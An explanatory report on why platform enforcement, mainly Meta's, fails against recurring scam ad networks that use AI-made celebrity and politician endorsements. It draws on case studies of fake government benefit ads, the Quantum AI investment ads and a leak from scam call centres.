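# Why platform enforcement fails against persistent, adaptive AI-enabled scam campaigns

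## How scam ads are bought, reviewed and removed

A scam ad is a paid advertisement meant to take money or personal data by deceit. Social media companies and search engines sell advertising space mostly through self-service websites, which scammers use alongside legitimate advertisers. Most of the scams make familiar offers, such as supposedly risk-free investments, nonexistent government benefits, or designer coats at a fifth of their usual price. Synthetic endorsements are newer. They are AI-made or AI-altered videos, recordings or images in which a real person, often a politician or celebrity, appears to recommend something they never recommended.

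Platforms delete scam ads in very large numbers, yet many of the operations behind them come back under new names. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content over most of 2025, according to its spokesman Andy Stone in an article reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

Most of the detailed evidence on how scam ads are bought, reviewed and removed concerns Meta. Reuters reviewed a cache of the company's internal documents, and Meta runs the Ad Library, a public, searchable database of ads on its platforms. Meta spokesman Andy Stone objected that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and ..." There is less evidence on Google, TikTok and X, but that doesn't show they are free of scam ads. Still, after studying online communities where fraudsters discuss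 their work, Meta staff concluded in April 2025 that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google.

### One ad, from account to takedown

Suppose a scam ad shows a prime minister praising a trading platform. The operator is the person or gang that runs the fake platform and keeps the money. The operator may leave the advertising to affiliates, independent marketers who earn a fee for each potential victim or sale they deliver. In that case, the person who uploads the ad may never speak to whoever takes the victim's savings.

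Advertisers buy and pay for ads through an ad account, and one operator may hold many. Advertising agencies also hold accounts, known as agency accounts, which they use for their clients or rent out, so the platform may know who the agency is but not the client. Some places, including Taiwan, require advertiser verification, an identity check that advertisers must pass before their ads can run. Elsewhere, an account can require little more than a name and a means of payment. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, accuses Meta of lacking adequate measures to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, often automatically. The finding is preliminary, and Meta can still contest it.

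Next the advertiser uploads the video, adds a link and chooses an audience. Scammers get the same tools for this as honest businesses. *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026), a short analysis by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, points out that buying ads lets scammers target people by age, interests or shopping habits.

The platform then reviews the ad, using automated and human checks before and while it runs. Some operators evade review by cloaking, which shows reviewers a harmless page and selected users the scam page. Review can also fail when the reviewer sees the scam but the platform's written rules don't cover it. Police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff judged that only 23 per cent of them broke the company's rules, according to Reuters; the others included promotions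 for fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as big technology firms. In another case, staff found $250,000 worth of crypto scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that existing policies would not flag it. Stone replied that Meta had removed those ads for other reasons.

Once an ad passes review, it enters an automated auction in which advertisers bid to show their ads to a user. Before the bidding, Meta's software estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraudster. The company bans those above a threshold of 95 per cent and charges suspects below it a higher price. The system that matches ads to people's interests also helps scammers, since a user who clicks on one scam ad is likely to see more. Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that the company was showing users ads with clear signs of fraud 15 billion times a day. That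 figure counts showings, while the 134 million removals are pieces of content, so one can't be expressed as a percentage of the other. A user would want to know the prevalence, which is the share of what people see that is scam advertising.

Clicking the ad leads to a landing page. If the page is a fake shop, the scam may end there, with a card payment and a parcel that never arrives. More than 40 per cent of the people who told the FTC they had lost money to a social media scam in 2025 said it began when they ordered something from an ad. Investment scams take longer. Victims go from an ad or post to a friendly adviser or a WhatsApp group full of supposedly successful investors, and then to a realistic trading site that displays invented profits. The site may even pay out a small withdrawal, which persuades people to put in more.

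The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes the last stages of the scam. Scammers offer victims loans to increase their "investment". When victims ask for their money back, the scammers demand taxes and fees, then vanish. Some victims then meet another fraudster who promises to recover their losses for a fee. Banks and payment companies are involved because the money has to pass through a payment system. In American investment fraud, that system is usually cryptocurrency, and complaints that mention it account for $7.2 billion of the $8.6 billion lost.

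Complaints about a scam ad may come from the victim, a user who recognised the scam, a politician impersonated in the ad, a bank, or a regulator (a public body that supervises platforms or financial firms), but complaints have a poor record. Reuters found that Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of these. A Canadian air force recruiter who lost control of her Facebook account to a crypto scammer estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports before it took the account offline. By then, at least five people had lost money. Both examples concern messages and hijacked profiles, which scammers can use for free, so they are only indirect evidence about paid ads. The Commission also faults Meta's tools for reporting ads. Stone said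 that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, though reports can fall for reasons other than a drop in scam ads.

If the platform agrees with the complaint, it takes down the ad, the page, the account or some combination of them. It may also record a strike, a rule violation that counts towards a ban. One strike rarely leads to a ban. According to a 2024 Meta document, the company didn't block small advertisers until they had at least eight flags for financial fraud.

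The operator then uploads the video again from another ad account. The trading site is still up, the people on the phones are still working, and they can still call anyone who has already given a telephone number.

### What a removal can hit

"Meta removed the scam" can therefore mean several different things, and they hurt the scammer to very different degrees.

| What someone removes | Who can do it | What the scammer needs in order to return |
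|---|---|---|
| The ad | The platform | Another upload, perhaps with small edits |
| The page or profile that shows the ad | The platform | A new profile, or one stolen from its owner |
| The ad account | The platform | Another account, whether opened, bought or rented |
| The website | The domain registrar or hosting company | A new web address and a copy of the site |
| The payment route | A bank, payment processor or crypto exchange | Another bank account, processor or crypto wallet |
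| The person | Police and courts; a platform only if it knows who the person is | A successor, or a false identity good enough to pass the next check |

The rows run roughly from easiest to hardest for a scammer to replace, but the order isn't fixed. An account is little harder to replace than an ad if agencies rent out accounts freely, but almost as hard to replace as the person behind it if the platform checks identity documents properly. Payment routes vary just as much. A scammer can create a crypto wallet in moments, while a payment processor that accepts cards is harder to find.

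Authorities have also targeted the infrastructure and payment services in the lower rows of the table. In May 2025 the FBI issued an alert about the infrastructure behind cryptocurrency investment scam websites, with a list of domains it attributed to one company, Funnull Technology. Such a list lets others block many sites at once. The FTC reached a settlement with Paddle, a British payment processor, over payments it had collected for alleged tech support scammers in Cyprus. Those scammers would need longer to replace a company willing to process their card payments than to copy a website, which they could do in an afternoon.

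Pursuing the scammers themselves is the most thorough remedy and the hardest to carry out. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia, which use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. An arrest there depends on a foreign police force, and the person arrested may be one of those victims. Police may also be unable to recover money sent abroad. In the case of the hijacked air force account, a police investigator in Edmonton helped trace C$65,000 to Nigeria and told Reuters that it had gone into bank accounts the police "can't touch."

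No single party controls every row. Platforms control the top three but generally can't see the payment. Banks can, but they generally don't see the ad that led to it. The Commission therefore suggests that Meta exchange signals about suspicious content with banks before the damage occurs.

### How much money people lose

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public, recorded $20.9 billion in losses in 2025, 26 per cent more than the year before. The FTC told Congress that people reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses that year, including $7.9 billion from investment scams. The FTC's database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, so adding the two totals would probably count some losses twice.

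Scams that began on social media account for $2.1 billion of the FTC's total for American losses, about eight times the 2020 figure. Investment scams made up $1.1 billion of the $2.1 billion. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) puts losses at about $794 million for Facebook, $425 million for WhatsApp, $234 million for Instagram and $599 million for all other social media. Meta's three services account for roughly 70 per cent of the losses, and the size of their audience must explain part of that share.

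The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025), from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, puts payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) at €4.2 billion in 2024, the latest full year available, up from €3.5 billion in 2023. Customers bore about 85 per cent of the losses on fraudulent bank transfers, mainly because scammers had tricked them into making the payments themselves.

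The figures for 2025 are piecemeal. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) puts euro-area payment fraud at €1.7 billion in the first half of the year, up 6 per cent. Belgian banks reported €369 million in fraudulent transactions for the full year, up 35 per cent, according to The Brussels Times' *Fraudulent bank transactions cost Belgians €369 million in 2025* (2026). The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026) reports that Irish losses grew by more than a quarter to about €180 million. Figures from the banking trade body UK Finance, reproduced in nocash.ro's *Fraud remains a national security threat as criminals steal almost £1.3 billion* (2026), show that British losses rose only 4 per cent, to £1.28 billion. Of the British cases in which victims sent the money themselves, 66 per cent started online.

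Totals based on victims' complaints are all too low, and nobody knows by how much. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer complaints organisation. The FTC also took no reports during the 2025 government shutdown. Allowing for unreported fraud, the agency has estimated that fraud may have cost American consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. That is about sixteen times the losses people reported for that year. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found that 15 per cent of online fraud victims go to the police and 44 per cent tell any organisation.

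None of these series isolates the losses from ads with synthetic endorsements. The European figures sort fraud by how the money moved, not by how the scam began. The FTC's social media figure combines ads with messages from friends' hacked accounts and romance scams. The FBI comes closest with a new label, "AI related", which covered $893 million in losses in 2025, including $632 million from investment fraud. But the label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Victims who believed a fake video was real have no reason to mention AI, and the FBI says many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. The label would also include scams that used AI only to write the messages.

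*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count of AI incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. If the FBI's AI figure doubles next year, any of the three could be the cause.

### Skill, platform choices or AI

Scam ads may keep coming back because scammers have money, staff and patience, and adjust to each new obstacle. Reuters reported that four fraudulent campaigns Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing it $67 million a month in advertising revenue, more than amateurs would spend. But customers that large are also hard to overlook, which suggests that the platforms could stop far more of these ads than they do, and have decided how much effort and lost revenue that is worth. The Commission leans toward this second explanation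 when it observes that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments.

AI is the third candidate, and the easiest to overrate. It lets a gang make false endorsements cheaply and hold thousands of differently worded conversations at once. But according to the FTC, reported losses to social media scams rose from $261 million in 2020 to $1.2 billion in 2022, before convincing AI video was cheap, and then to $2.1 billion in 2025. About half of the increase had happened by the end of 2022. AI can't have started the increase, but it may well have kept losses rising after 2022 or changed who falls for the ads.

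National totals are of little further use here because all three causes affected them at once. Cases in which one cause changed while the others stayed roughly the same are more informative: a platform that tightened its checks and later relaxed them, a country that began requiring identity documents from advertisers, and an operation that kept its script and replaced only the face.

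## Fake government benefits: an American ad network that kept returning

For years, advertisers on Facebook and Instagram have offered Americans government money that does not exist, such as stimulus cheques, grocery cards for pensioners and a $6,400 subsidy. Researchers can follow these ads unusually well because many of them feature presidents or government programmes and so count as ads about "social issues, elections or politics". Meta keeps such ads in the Ad Library for seven years, along with who paid for them and how much. Most other ads disappear from the library when they stop running.

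Political advertisers in the United States also have to pass a special identity check, so the fake benefits case shows how well such a check worked against people with a strong reason to evade it.

### The Patriot Democracy network

In December 2023 the verified Facebook page of Adam Klotz, a Fox News weather forecaster, began running video ads that used AI imitations of Donald Trump's or Joe Biden's voice to promise $6,400 to anyone who filled in a form. Hackers had taken over the page, and Klotz didn't know about the ads until ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, contacted him in August 2024. By then the page had run more than 300 of them. Fox News asked Meta to remove the ads and give Klotz his page back, but the ads kept running until early October, and he still had no access when ProPublica published its story later that month.

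The page was one of 232 in a network called Patriot Democracy, named after a web address that appeared in many of its ads. ProPublica investigated the network with the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), a non-profit that researches large technology companies, drew on the same pooled data for *Meta Hosts Sprawling Pro-Trump Scam Ad Network as Election Nears*, published in October 2024. Patriot Democracy had spent more than $13 million on more than 110,000 ads since 2020. ProPublica also found seven smaller networks of the same type. Together, the eight networks had spent just over $25 million on ads, which Meta had shown nearly 900 million times.

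Most of these networks belonged to lead-generation companies, which collect people's personal details and sell them to telemarketers, who might offer a real product or another scam. Ads for health subsidies often led to insurance agents who, to earn a commission, changed people's existing health plans or signed them up for plans they weren't eligible for. Some victims lost their insurance, and others got unexpected tax bills because the agent had understated their income. The networks also sold Trump souvenirs. Sam Roberson, a 57-year-old Texan, bought 11 coins for his grandchildren for $39.99. The coins arrived, but two weeks later the seller charged his card another $29.99 for a membership he hadn't noticed.

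A lead-generation company can sell a person's details as soon as they submit the form, so it may already have been paid by the time Meta takes down the ad.

Meta stopped about 7,000 of Patriot Democracy's ads, roughly 6 per cent. That figure is too low as a measure of everything Meta did, because ProPublica could count only ads that carried their own removal notice. When Meta took down a whole page, the ads on it didn't get one. But Meta had also removed fewer than half of the network's pages before the reporters got in touch. And it was slow. Users had seen the 7,000 ads nearly 60 million times before Meta stopped them, or more than 8,000 times each. The average ad across all eight networks had fewer than 6,000 showings, so the ads that Meta stopped had already had at least a normal run. (Perhaps an ad needs a large audience before anyone complains about it.)

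Meta also missed copies of ads it had already banned. A page called Stars and Stripes Supply ran seven versions of one ad. TTP found that Meta had removed three and left four up, although Meta's own systems had identified all seven as having the same content.

After ProPublica shared its findings, Meta removed a large share of the pages. Four of the networks still ran more than 5,000 ads that October, and Patriot Democracy opened an average of two new pages a day in the first half of the month. Jeff Allen, a former Meta data scientist, told ProPublica that such networks exploit the way Facebook connects one page to several ad accounts and user profiles. Meta spokesperson Margarita Franklin replied that the company had already disabled many of the pages and had now acted against the rest. She called scams "a highly adversarial space" and said Meta keeps updating its systems.

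Two American officials got a quicker result without going through Meta. Alaska's chief insurance investigator and the lawyer for Ventura County, California, had found ads for burial insurance that used their official seals without permission. They traced the ads to a small group of companies and sent them letters threatening legal action. Both said the ads with their seals stopped soon afterwards. But about 18 months later, in October 2024, one of the companies was still offering homeowners $100,000 in "cash back".

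### How TTP found 63 advertisers in 2025

TTP searched the Ad Library again the following summer, and the results appeared in the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads* in October 2025. The researchers started from Meta's own lists of the biggest political advertisers in the United States. They took the lists for one day, seven days, 30 days and 90 days, all ending on 1 July 2025, and went through the first 15 pages of each. They counted an advertiser as a scammer if it met at least two of these criteria:

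- Its ads offered government benefits that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as fake.
- Its ads used tactics that the FTC lists as signs of a scam, such as a false deadline.
- Several people had complained to the Better Business Bureau that it had scammed them.
- It resembled the network that TTP and ProPublica had exposed in 2024.
- Meta had removed some of its ads for deceptive business practices.

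The 63 advertisers that qualified had run more than 150,000 political ads and spent $49 million over their lifetimes. Some of the ads were synthetic endorsements like Patriot Democracy's, but with moving faces. An advertiser called Get Covered Today altered a video of Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, so that she seemed to tell Americans to claim a $5,000 cheque on an official site. It also used Senator Bernie Sanders to promote the same offer. Another advertiser, Asking America, used the Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Elizabeth Warren. Meta requires political advertisers to declare such alterations, but TTP found no declarations on these ads.

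The $49 million leaves out every scam with no political content, which probably includes most investment scams, and every advertiser too small to reach the top of the lists. Not all of the money went on fake benefits or faked politicians, either. TTP also counted six accounts that promoted an investment newsletter and two sellers of "free" Trump merchandise whose customers complained about recurring charges. The advertisers TTP counted spent at least $18 million in the 90-day period, and about a third of that came from those eight accounts.

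Meta had removed ads from all 63 advertisers within the previous year, so it had evidence against each of them, yet many of them carried on. This doesn't mean that Meta catches every scammer at least once. Removals were one of the five criteria TTP used to choose its sample, so an advertiser that Meta had never caught was less likely to be on the list.

Meta had disabled 35 of the accounts, and 30 of the 63 advertisers were still running ads on 30 September 2025. Those figures add up to 65, so at least two advertisers were still running ads after Meta had disabled an account of theirs, and more were if any of the 63 had stopped without being disabled. TTP doesn't explain the overlap. The most likely reason is the one Allen gave in 2024, that a page can use several ad accounts, so it can lose one and advertise through another. Meta may also have restored some accounts. Six accounts had spent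 more than $1 million each before Meta disabled or deleted them.

### 59 copies of one ad

Senior Health Daily USA, a page created on 26 May 2025, spent $637,908 on Meta ads in the 30 days from 2 June, about $21,000 a day. It outspent JPMorgan Chase in that period, and only four US political advertisers spent more.

In July the page advertised a "spending card" for people on Medicare, the public health insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65. The video opened with a picture of Trump, and a voice called the card the president's "first divine act" for people on Medicare. A link led to a web page warning that enrolment would close at midnight, and then to an online chat with "Emily from Benefit Journal". TTP's researchers tried different answers to Emily's questions. Each time, Emily told them that they qualified and gave them a phone number with a countdown timer beside it.

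The page uploaded this ad 59 times without changing it. Meta removed more than three quarters of the copies but left the page free to upload more. A new batch ran in August. By the time TTP published its findings, the page had spent more than $1.3 million, about $600,000 of it after 1 July.

Meta caught most of the copies, which is quite good by the usual measure. But if one copy in four survives, an advertiser can make up for the losses by uploading four times as many, and uploading an identical video takes almost no work. The removed copies may also have reached some victims first. Removing ads at that rate would hurt the advertiser only if each removal brought the whole page closer to a ban, but Meta's strike limits were high. Another advertiser in the sample, Hannah Grace, lost dozens of ads and was still running new ones in late July.

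This advertiser didn't need much technical skill, or even much AI. Going by TTP's description, the ad contained a picture of Trump and a narrator, but no faked speech by Trump. The operator didn't even alter the video between uploads, which is about the least someone would do to evade an automated filter. Franklin told ProPublica in 2024 that Meta trains its systems to recognise images and videos from ads it has removed. It is unclear why those systems let through exact copies of this ad.

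### The details they reused

Every political ad on Meta must carry a "paid for by" disclaimer, with contact details that anyone can look up in the Ad Library. In 2024 these disclaimers exposed Patriot Democracy. They all led to the same page about dental insurance, on one of three websites: patriotdemocracy.com, tacticalempowerment.com and informedempowerment.com. The same phone numbers and addresses appeared on many pages, and the three sites shared a server. TTP published the names of the sites and explained how they connected the ads.

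Several of the largest advertisers in the 2025 sample still had disclaimers that fitted this pattern. TTP names Hannah Grace, Get Covered Today and Asking America. Hannah Grace spent more than $600,000 in the 90 days to 1 July.

Senior Health Daily USA belonged to another cluster. Its disclaimer named American Relief Programs, as did the disclaimers of about two dozen other advertisers in the sample. One page, Health Benefits for Seniors, gave the same email address and spent more than $900,000 before Meta deactivated it. TTP doesn't claim that this cluster and Patriot Democracy had the same owner, and nobody has publicly identified who controls either.

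The web address ushealthsubsidy.com also appears in both of TTP's investigations. In May 2024 an ad with Biden's altered voice sent people there. The site was offline by that October, but in spring 2025 an ad with a fake Trump sent people to the same address, this time for a $5,000 cheque. The chat persona Emily had also appeared before, as "Emily from Health Benefits", on a site that Patriot Democracy advertised in July 2024. Neither link is conclusive, since anyone can register an abandoned web address and several businesses may use the same chat software. But they are good reasons to look more closely at an advertiser, and Meta could have found them with a text search.

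An honest advertising agency may put the same phone number on the ads of 20 clients, so Meta could fairly object to banning accounts automatically when contact details match. That objection is weaker against holding an ad until a person has checked it, particularly when the match is with a network that Meta has already taken down. Meta does compare other details across accounts, including payment information and devices, according to Franklin.

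The scammers' behaviour is perhaps the better evidence. They had a strong reason to drop identifiers that two organisations had just published, and replacing them would have taken a few dollars and an afternoon. Yet some scammers kept the old ones for at least nine months. People who adapt to enforcement presumably change whatever gets them caught, so these identifiers probably weren't getting them caught very often.

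### How they passed the identity check

To run political ads in the United States, the person in charge of an account must send Meta an official identity document and an American postal address. The page must also say who is paying. Meta tightened this second requirement in 2019 by asking organisations for a tax number, an election registration number or a government website and email address, with easier terms for local groups and candidates. It later relaxed the rule to let advertisers give the name of their own Facebook page. ProPublica found more than 100,000 ads whose disclaimers didn't accurately name who was responsible. The ads on Klotz's page, for example, named a "Klotz Policy Group" that doesn't appear in any business register the reporters searched.

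One way to get through the check without revealing who you are is to steal a page, as someone did with Klotz's. Another is to put the business in someone else's name. A former insurance broker told ProPublica that her then boyfriend, a marketer, had registered a company in her name without permission and used her as "another person to hide behind" on Facebook. He didn't respond to ProPublica's questions.

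The cheapest way to get approval for political ads may be to buy an account that already has it. *For Sale on Facebook*, a September 2024 report from the Tech Transparency Project (TTP), describes people in Facebook groups openly offering accounts approved to run American political ads, sometimes with the identity documents. One website listed such accounts at about $11 to $18 each. At the rate Senior Health Daily USA was spending in June 2025, $18 would pay for a little over a minute of advertising. TTP couldn't establish how Patriot Democracy got its approvals, and the listings don't prove that the accounts work. But dozens of the network's pages had managers abroad, in countries including Vietnam, Bangladesh and the Philippines, even though someone had shown Meta American documents for those pages.

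Meta's verification is weak because Meta checks a person once and then trusts the account, whoever uses it afterwards. Even the first check seems to have been loose. TTP points out that the disclaimers for Health Benefits for Seniors lacked the website and postal address that Meta's rules require. Software can detect such omissions automatically.

Identity checks may still be useful. Google's rules were stricter than Meta's at the time. It accepted only a tax number or an election registration to verify an organisation, and since 2021 it has required American health insurance advertisers to prove both their identity and their licence. ProPublica compared the two companies' rules but counted only Meta's ads, so we can't tell from its comparison how much stricter rules help. Taiwan's mandatory checks for advertisers are a better test.

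The rules for political ads did help by creating the public record that let a handful of outsiders connect hundreds of pages. As a barrier to scammers, though, they may have done some harm, because they made the scammers look official. "Government Cash Program", one of Patriot Democracy's pages, had the same kind of "paid for by" line as a senator's ads and a label that read "Government Website".

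### The same offers in 2026

Meta declined to discuss the 2025 findings with TTP. It told The New York Times, which covered them in *Spam and Scams Proliferate in Facebook’s Political Ads* (2025), that it enforced its rules vigorously, would invest in new technical defences, and faced scammers who "constantly evolve their tactics". Two members of Congress, Dingell and Pfluger (2025), wrote to Meta that month to complain that the company had let repeat offenders keep advertising.

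Medicare offers have since grown, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose study the technology columnist Kurt Knutsson described for Fox News. The group looked at the 30 Medicare scam advertisers that had spent the most on Meta. Their ads were shown 215 million times in the year to March 2026, almost six times as often as in all earlier years on record combined. Some of that growth may reflect turnover among advertisers, since scam accounts are often short-lived and a list of the largest will contain few old ones. People over 65 saw 73 per cent of the showings. The group estimates that Meta earned $14.3 million from these advertisers, including $3.7 million from ads that it later removed.

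The researchers also found another batch of 86 identical ads, of which Meta had rejected 48 and allowed 38. Meta rejected a smaller share of these than of the copies of Senior Health Daily USA's ad, but a larger share than of the seven souvenir ads in 2024. Critics of Meta chose which examples to publish, so these three cases can't show whether its matching has improved, only that the problem remained.

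Meta told Knutsson that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them, and that it was expanding advertiser verification. Since June 2026, under its current policy, *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, Meta has also used software to detect images and video made with other companies' AI tools. It adds an "AI Info" label to the ads it detects, but users have to open a menu to see the label, and it discloses only that AI made the video, not that the grocery card is fake.

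Other advertisers have moved to new offers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) describes more than 20 pages that spent $3.1 million advertising a nonexistent national permit to carry a concealed gun. The ads often targeted pensioners and veterans, and some cloned the voices of police officers, celebrities or politicians. At least ten of the pages appeared to belong to one network.

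The "senior cards" are also still around. Graphika's *Scammers Post Meta Ads Offering Free Phones and Financial Aid* (2026) examined 12 ads that were active that August. Some showed elderly people, very likely AI-generated, recommending the offer. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, traced the ads to seven Facebook pages and accounts with generic photos and hardly any posts. All seven listed the same business address in Pasadena, California.

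## Fake investment schemes: from Quantum AI to the campaigns of 2026

Fake investments can be sold almost anywhere, whereas fake government benefits appeal only to people who live in the country that supposedly pays them. Scammers have sold fake investments the same way for years. A video shows a public figure recommending a way to make money, with a link to a page that looks like a news article. The article ends with a contact form, and anyone who fills it in gets a call from a salesperson.

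The Ad Library doesn't show spending for most of these ads because they don't count as political, so nobody can total it as TTP did for the benefits ads. Researchers have had to rely on the few ads that Meta labelled as political and on security companies' counts. In 2025 they also got much better evidence from a leak inside two call-centre operations of the kind that makes those calls.

### Quantum AI, 2022 to 2024

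In a Facebook ad for an investment scheme called Quantum AI, Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, appeared to announce a plan to "pull British citizens out of the crisis". Someone had used AI to alter footage of a speech about energy that he had given in Scotland the previous summer. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Doctored footage and hijacked accounts* (2024), the Quantum AI campaign ran faked videos of politicians on Facebook and Instagram from 2022 to early 2024. Its ads also featured Rishi Sunak, Boris Johnson, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Angelina Jolie and Ryan Reynolds.

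The scammers adapted the story to each country. British ads presented Quantum AI as a government initiative. In EU countries, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appeared to promote a "European Partnership", whose counterfeit website promised €300 a day on an investment of €300. The scammers doctored footage from broadcasters in Britain and Ireland and from media in six other countries.

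In February 2024, 1,200 ads mentioning Quantum AI were active on Meta's platforms, some with AI-made video. In Britain, 321 Quantum AI ads carried the political label. They had up to 1.2 million views and cost between £15,000 and £31,000. The real totals are probably much higher, because reporters found identical videos without the label. As in the American benefits network, the scammers seem to have hijacked verified Facebook pages, which belonged to politicians and political organisations in Bolivia, India, Mexico and Brazil.

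Quantum AI accounts also posted deepfakes on TikTok, YouTube and X. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism didn't count these, and some may have been ordinary posts rather than ads, so they can't be compared with the figures for Meta. Meta replied that it had removed the ads and had specialised systems for detecting "celeb-bait", its name for scams that misuse famous people. TikTok said it had removed the videos that reporters flagged and would search for more. Google said it had first detected the scam in 2023, had immediately suspended several advertisers and had closed their YouTube channels. Its reply suggests that Quantum AI was buying ads from Google too. The article quotes no reply from X.

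*How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease*, by the consumer group Which?, describes another case that used Starmer's face. A 61-year-old former police officer from Belfast saw a Facebook ad in which Starmer and the broadcaster Piers Morgan discussed investment bonds. Later that day she saw another video, in which the consumer journalist Martin Lewis seemed to promote the same bonds. She lost £2,350. The two videos must have looked to her like independent recommendations.

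### The same recipe in 2026

Between 9 February and 5 March 2026, researchers at the Romanian security company Bitdefender analysed 310 scam campaigns that used paid ads on Meta's platforms. Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* (2026) reports more than 26,000 sightings of the ads, in at least 25 countries and more than 15 languages. Poland had the most, followed by Italy, Spain and France.

Many of these ads presented a scandal rather than a plan like the one Starmer announced. In one script, a journalist confronts a banker on live television, and the banker rips off the microphone and storms out. The British version used Nigel Farage, Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England and the BBC's name. The Swiss version used the head of UBS, and the Canadian version used the head of the Royal Bank. Other ads announced a celebrity's secret will or a politician's arrest.

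Scammers introduce the investment once the reader is curious. One Romanian page, made to look like a real news site, described a quarrel between a television host and her guest over whether his investment scheme worked. It then told readers to use the guest's link and deposit at least 1,200 lei, about €235.

It is unclear how many of these campaigns contained a synthetic endorsement. Bitdefender mentions deepfakes of Romania's central bank governor and of its own founder, Florin Talpeș. But it describes many of the other campaigns only by their headlines and cloned news pages, which a scammer could make without AI video. The operators also took care to hide the links' real destinations from Meta's reviewers.

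In June, Bitdefender wrote that the same playbook was "now reappearing across APAC markets" (Asia-Pacific). Security Point Break's *Scam, Scam, Scam* (2026) gives the company's figures for 13 countries there, with more than 400,000 sightings from more than 12,000 campaigns between January and April. The scammers probably didn't move to the region because Bitdefender exposed them in March, since the APAC count began in January and the March report had already listed campaigns in Australia, Japan, Malaysia and the Philippines. The APAC count is almost 40 times the number of campaigns in the March report, but this doesn't show growth on that scale, because it covers four months and also includes phishing forms and malicious downloads.

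ESET, a Slovak security company, has the longest series of figures. It uses the name Nomani for a family of scams, mostly fake investments but also quack remedies. BetaNews' *Social media deepfake scams push fraudulent investment schemes* reported a 335 per cent rise in detections in the second half of 2024, when ESET first described these scams. Some of that rise may reflect ESET learning what to look for. Detections grew by another 62 per cent in 2025, according to ESET (2025), which blocked more than 64,000 different web addresses that year.

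Within 2025, however, detections fell by 37 per cent from the first half to the second. The Hacker News' *Nomani Investment Scam Surges 62%* (2025) took this as a sign that police pressure was forcing the scammers to change their methods. ESET called it only "a hint of improvement" and noted that scammers had cut their campaigns to a few hours and were increasingly using forms built into the social networks instead of outside websites. If ESET mainly detects outside websites, as its figures suggest, that switch alone would lower its count, even if just as many people were handing over their phone numbers. The summary of its next report, ESET (2026), doesn't mention Nomani.

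The ESET and Bitdefender reports are good evidence of what the scams look like and how they change, but they are a poor guide to how many there are. Both companies see only what reaches their customers or what their researchers collect, and both sell protection against the scams they count. ESET found the most Nomani scams in Czechia, Japan, Slovakia, Spain and Poland, but it warns that its products have long been common in many of these countries. Bitdefender's 26,000 sightings over 25 days are a very small sample compared with the 15 billion showings a day that Meta's staff estimated.

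### The business behind the form

In March 2025 the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published "Scam Empire" with Swedish Television and about 30 other media organisations. An anonymous source had given Swedish Television 1.9 terabytes of files from call centres, including more than 20,000 hours of recorded phone calls.

The files came from two operations. The smaller, A.K. Group, was an office-based business in Tbilisi, Georgia, with about 85 staff, according to the *Scam Empire FAQ* by Qurium, a digital forensics group that worked on the leak. The larger, which Qurium calls the Sapphire Network, employed at least 480 people in Israel, Bulgaria, Ukraine, Spain and Cyprus. Both had human resources departments, training courses and leaderboards for the best sellers. Together they had taken at least $275 million from about 32,000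 people since 2021.

Reporters reached 182 of those people, and 166 said they had been scammed, according to OCCRP. Their confirmed losses came to more than $21 million, an average of over $120,000 each. The average across the whole Sapphire Network was about $9,000, so the reporters evidently spoke to people who had lost far more than most.

The Sapphire Network left the advertising to affiliates. Qurium's *THE HUNT* describes how a viewer of an ad becomes what the call centre calls a depositor:

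1. The call centre creates a trading platform with its own name, logo and website.
2. It lists an offer on GetLinked, an online marketplace for affiliates, with the country and language it wants and the fee it will pay.
3. An affiliate buys ads for the offer under a generic name, such as "Quantum AI" or "Bitcoin Billionaire". The ads don't mention the platform where the victim's money will go.
4. The victim fills in a form. GetLinked records which affiliate brought the victim and passes the details to the call centre.
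5. An agent phones and guides the victim through a first deposit of €250.
6. The call centre pays the affiliate, usually about $1,000.
7. Other agents press the victim to invest more. Qurium's name for this stage is "the milking".

In the leak, Quantum AI is a name that affiliates reuse on ads for many different platforms, rather than the company or gang it appeared to be.

Affiliates earn a fee only when someone who fills in the sign-up form makes a deposit. About one person in 14 does, so a fee of $1,000 per depositor works out at roughly $70 per form. The fee depends on how much money the call centre expects to get. Qurium (2025) found payments of $1,350 for a Canadian victim and $1,250 for a Spanish one.

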